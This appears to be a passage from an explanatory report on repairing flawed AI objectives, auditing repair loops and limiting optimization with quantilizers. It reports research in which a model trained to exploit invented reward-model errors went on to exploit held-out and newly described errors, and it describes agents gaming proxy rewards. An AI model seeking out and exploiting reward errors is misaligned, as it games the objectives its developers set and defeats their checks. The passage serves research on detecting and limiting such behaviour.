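Repairing an objective removes the optimum that the search found, and an optimizer then moves to the highest-scoring option that remains. How much the repair helps depends on how many other exploits it removes.

Checking that the old failures are gone is a poor test. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This was often much faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent handled every old case and still failed on others. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the old cases could still occur in testing. The final agents passed all of them, but the median agent still crashed about once in 1,000 episodes.

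Repairs can also fail because the search behind them was weak. The main repair for image classifiers is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Athalye and colleagues could not break adversarial training or one other approach. One adversarially trained classifier kept 47% accuracy under their attacks, while most of the other defences fell below 10%. But when researchers combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, they trained against a weaker attack. Their classifier scored 80% against that attack but only 30% against the stronger one, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

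#### Exploits that training never rewarded

Repair is also harder if a model has learned to pursue the score itself. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong. They trained a model on artificial documents describing all 52, then rewarded it for exploiting 47. The model also began to exploit the other five much more often. When a news article in a conversation described a new error, such as a preference for unnecessary blocks of code, the model sometimes exploited that too.

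This suggests that removing the reward for known exploits may not be enough once training has taught a model to look for exploits in general. If developers repaired the 47 errors afterwards, the model might exploit the other five more. Nobody tested this, and the set-up made generalisation easier because the documents described every error in the original list. Models that did not receive the documents exploited the held-out errors much less. An ordinary model would have to learn about an error from its training data, a conversation or trial and error.

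#### Evidence that repair works

Repeated repair can reduce exploitation substantially, as it did on four of the benchmarks that BenchJack audited and in the reward model retrained on Adv-RM's attacks. In each case, though, the improvement was measured with the same attacker that had guided the repairs.

Athalye and colleagues compare a final attack, designed with full knowledge of the repaired system, to testing a model on data not used in training. An auditor can apply this idea by keeping one search method out of the repair process and using it only at the end. If that method finds an exploit and the designers make another repair, the method no longer provides an independent test.

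Repair loops also tend to stop too early, because they usually end at the first null result. Suppose an objective has five exploits, each search has an 80% chance of finding one of those that remain, and each repair removes only the exploit found. The chance of removing all five before a search finds nothing is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the loop stops too early 67% of the time. If the auditor requires three null results in a row, the chance of stopping too early falls to about 4%, provided the searches are independent. Repeating the same deterministic search would not reduce it.

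### Limiting the optimizer to the strength tested

Developers can limit how hard the deployed system optimizes instead of trying to make the objective safe for any optimizer. A proxy with a harmful optimum may still be useful under weak optimization, as Goldilocks' law suggests. The simplest way to limit optimization is to use the same procedure in deployment as in the audit, with the same starting model, range of actions and number of samples.

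The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, provides a mathematical guarantee. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes it as ranking actions by proxy score and choosing at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best one. The top few percent is measured over a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take.

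Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and let q be the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. Within the top fraction, it divides each probability by q so that the total is 1. Everything below the cutoff gets zero, and an action on the cutoff gets something in between. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, with zero for harmless actions. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

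expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q.

With q = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01, at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The clinic example shows that the full increase can occur. If the base distribution gives all 64 schedules the same probability, the four that treat a single patient make up the top sixteenth. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 always picks one of them, sixteen times as often as the base distribution does. If the base distribution instead follows a manager who sends patients away on one day in 10,000, the same quantilizer sends them away on at most one day in 625.

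This bound combines well with a null result. After n clean draws from the base distribution, the rule of three limits the harmful share to 3/n, so a quantilizer chooses a harmful action with probability at most 3/(nq). The table assumes 10,000 clean draws and proxy scores that follow a bell curve:

| q | Harmful actions, at most (95% confidence) | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base average |
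|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 30% | 3.37 |

Each step down multiplies the possible harm by ten, but the score rises by less each time. The last column also shows how much performance is lost, since the best of a million draws would average 4.86. The loss is far greater for unusual achievements, because the limit applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If the base distribution solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in ten million.

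Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because n draws can make any output at most n times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit and a higher average proxy score. With a hundredfold limit, it averages 2.67 standard deviations above the base, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. No method with this limit can average higher, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows.

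A KL penalty doesn't provide this protection. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a policy moved only about 0.02 nats from the base distribution but made a set of one-in-a-trillion outputs a billion times more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 moves 4.6 nats but can't make any output more than a hundred times as likely.

#### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary actions already carry a substantial risk, multiplying it by a hundred could be disastrous. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. These effects may balance out in the base distribution, but the quantilizer could keep the bad ones without the good ones that offset them.

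A quantilizer's limit on expected harm can also fail when it makes several decisions separately. Suppose harm occurs only if two decisions both fall in the top eighth of their base distributions. Sampling from the base distributions produces this combination one time in 64. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that makes each decision separately produces it every time, so expected harm rises 64-fold instead of eightfold. Ranking pairs of decisions together restores the eightfold limit, but each decision then improves less. If the harm from the two decisions adds up, the eightfold limit holds even when they are made separately.

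Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary optimizer made the robot lean until it fell over. In another, an agent playing video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points indefinitely. The third task was to drive a car up a hill.

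In all three tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than an agent that maximised the proxy. But imitating all the recorded play did somewhat better than quantilizing in the pinball and car tasks. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while those with larger q hardly improved on it. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the highest-scoring recordings, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

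Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on how the proxy goes wrong. Quantilization has the best worst-case guarantee when the proxy can underrate actions only to a limited degree, even if it can overrate them without limit. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only to a limited degree, either pure imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee. If it can do both without limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.
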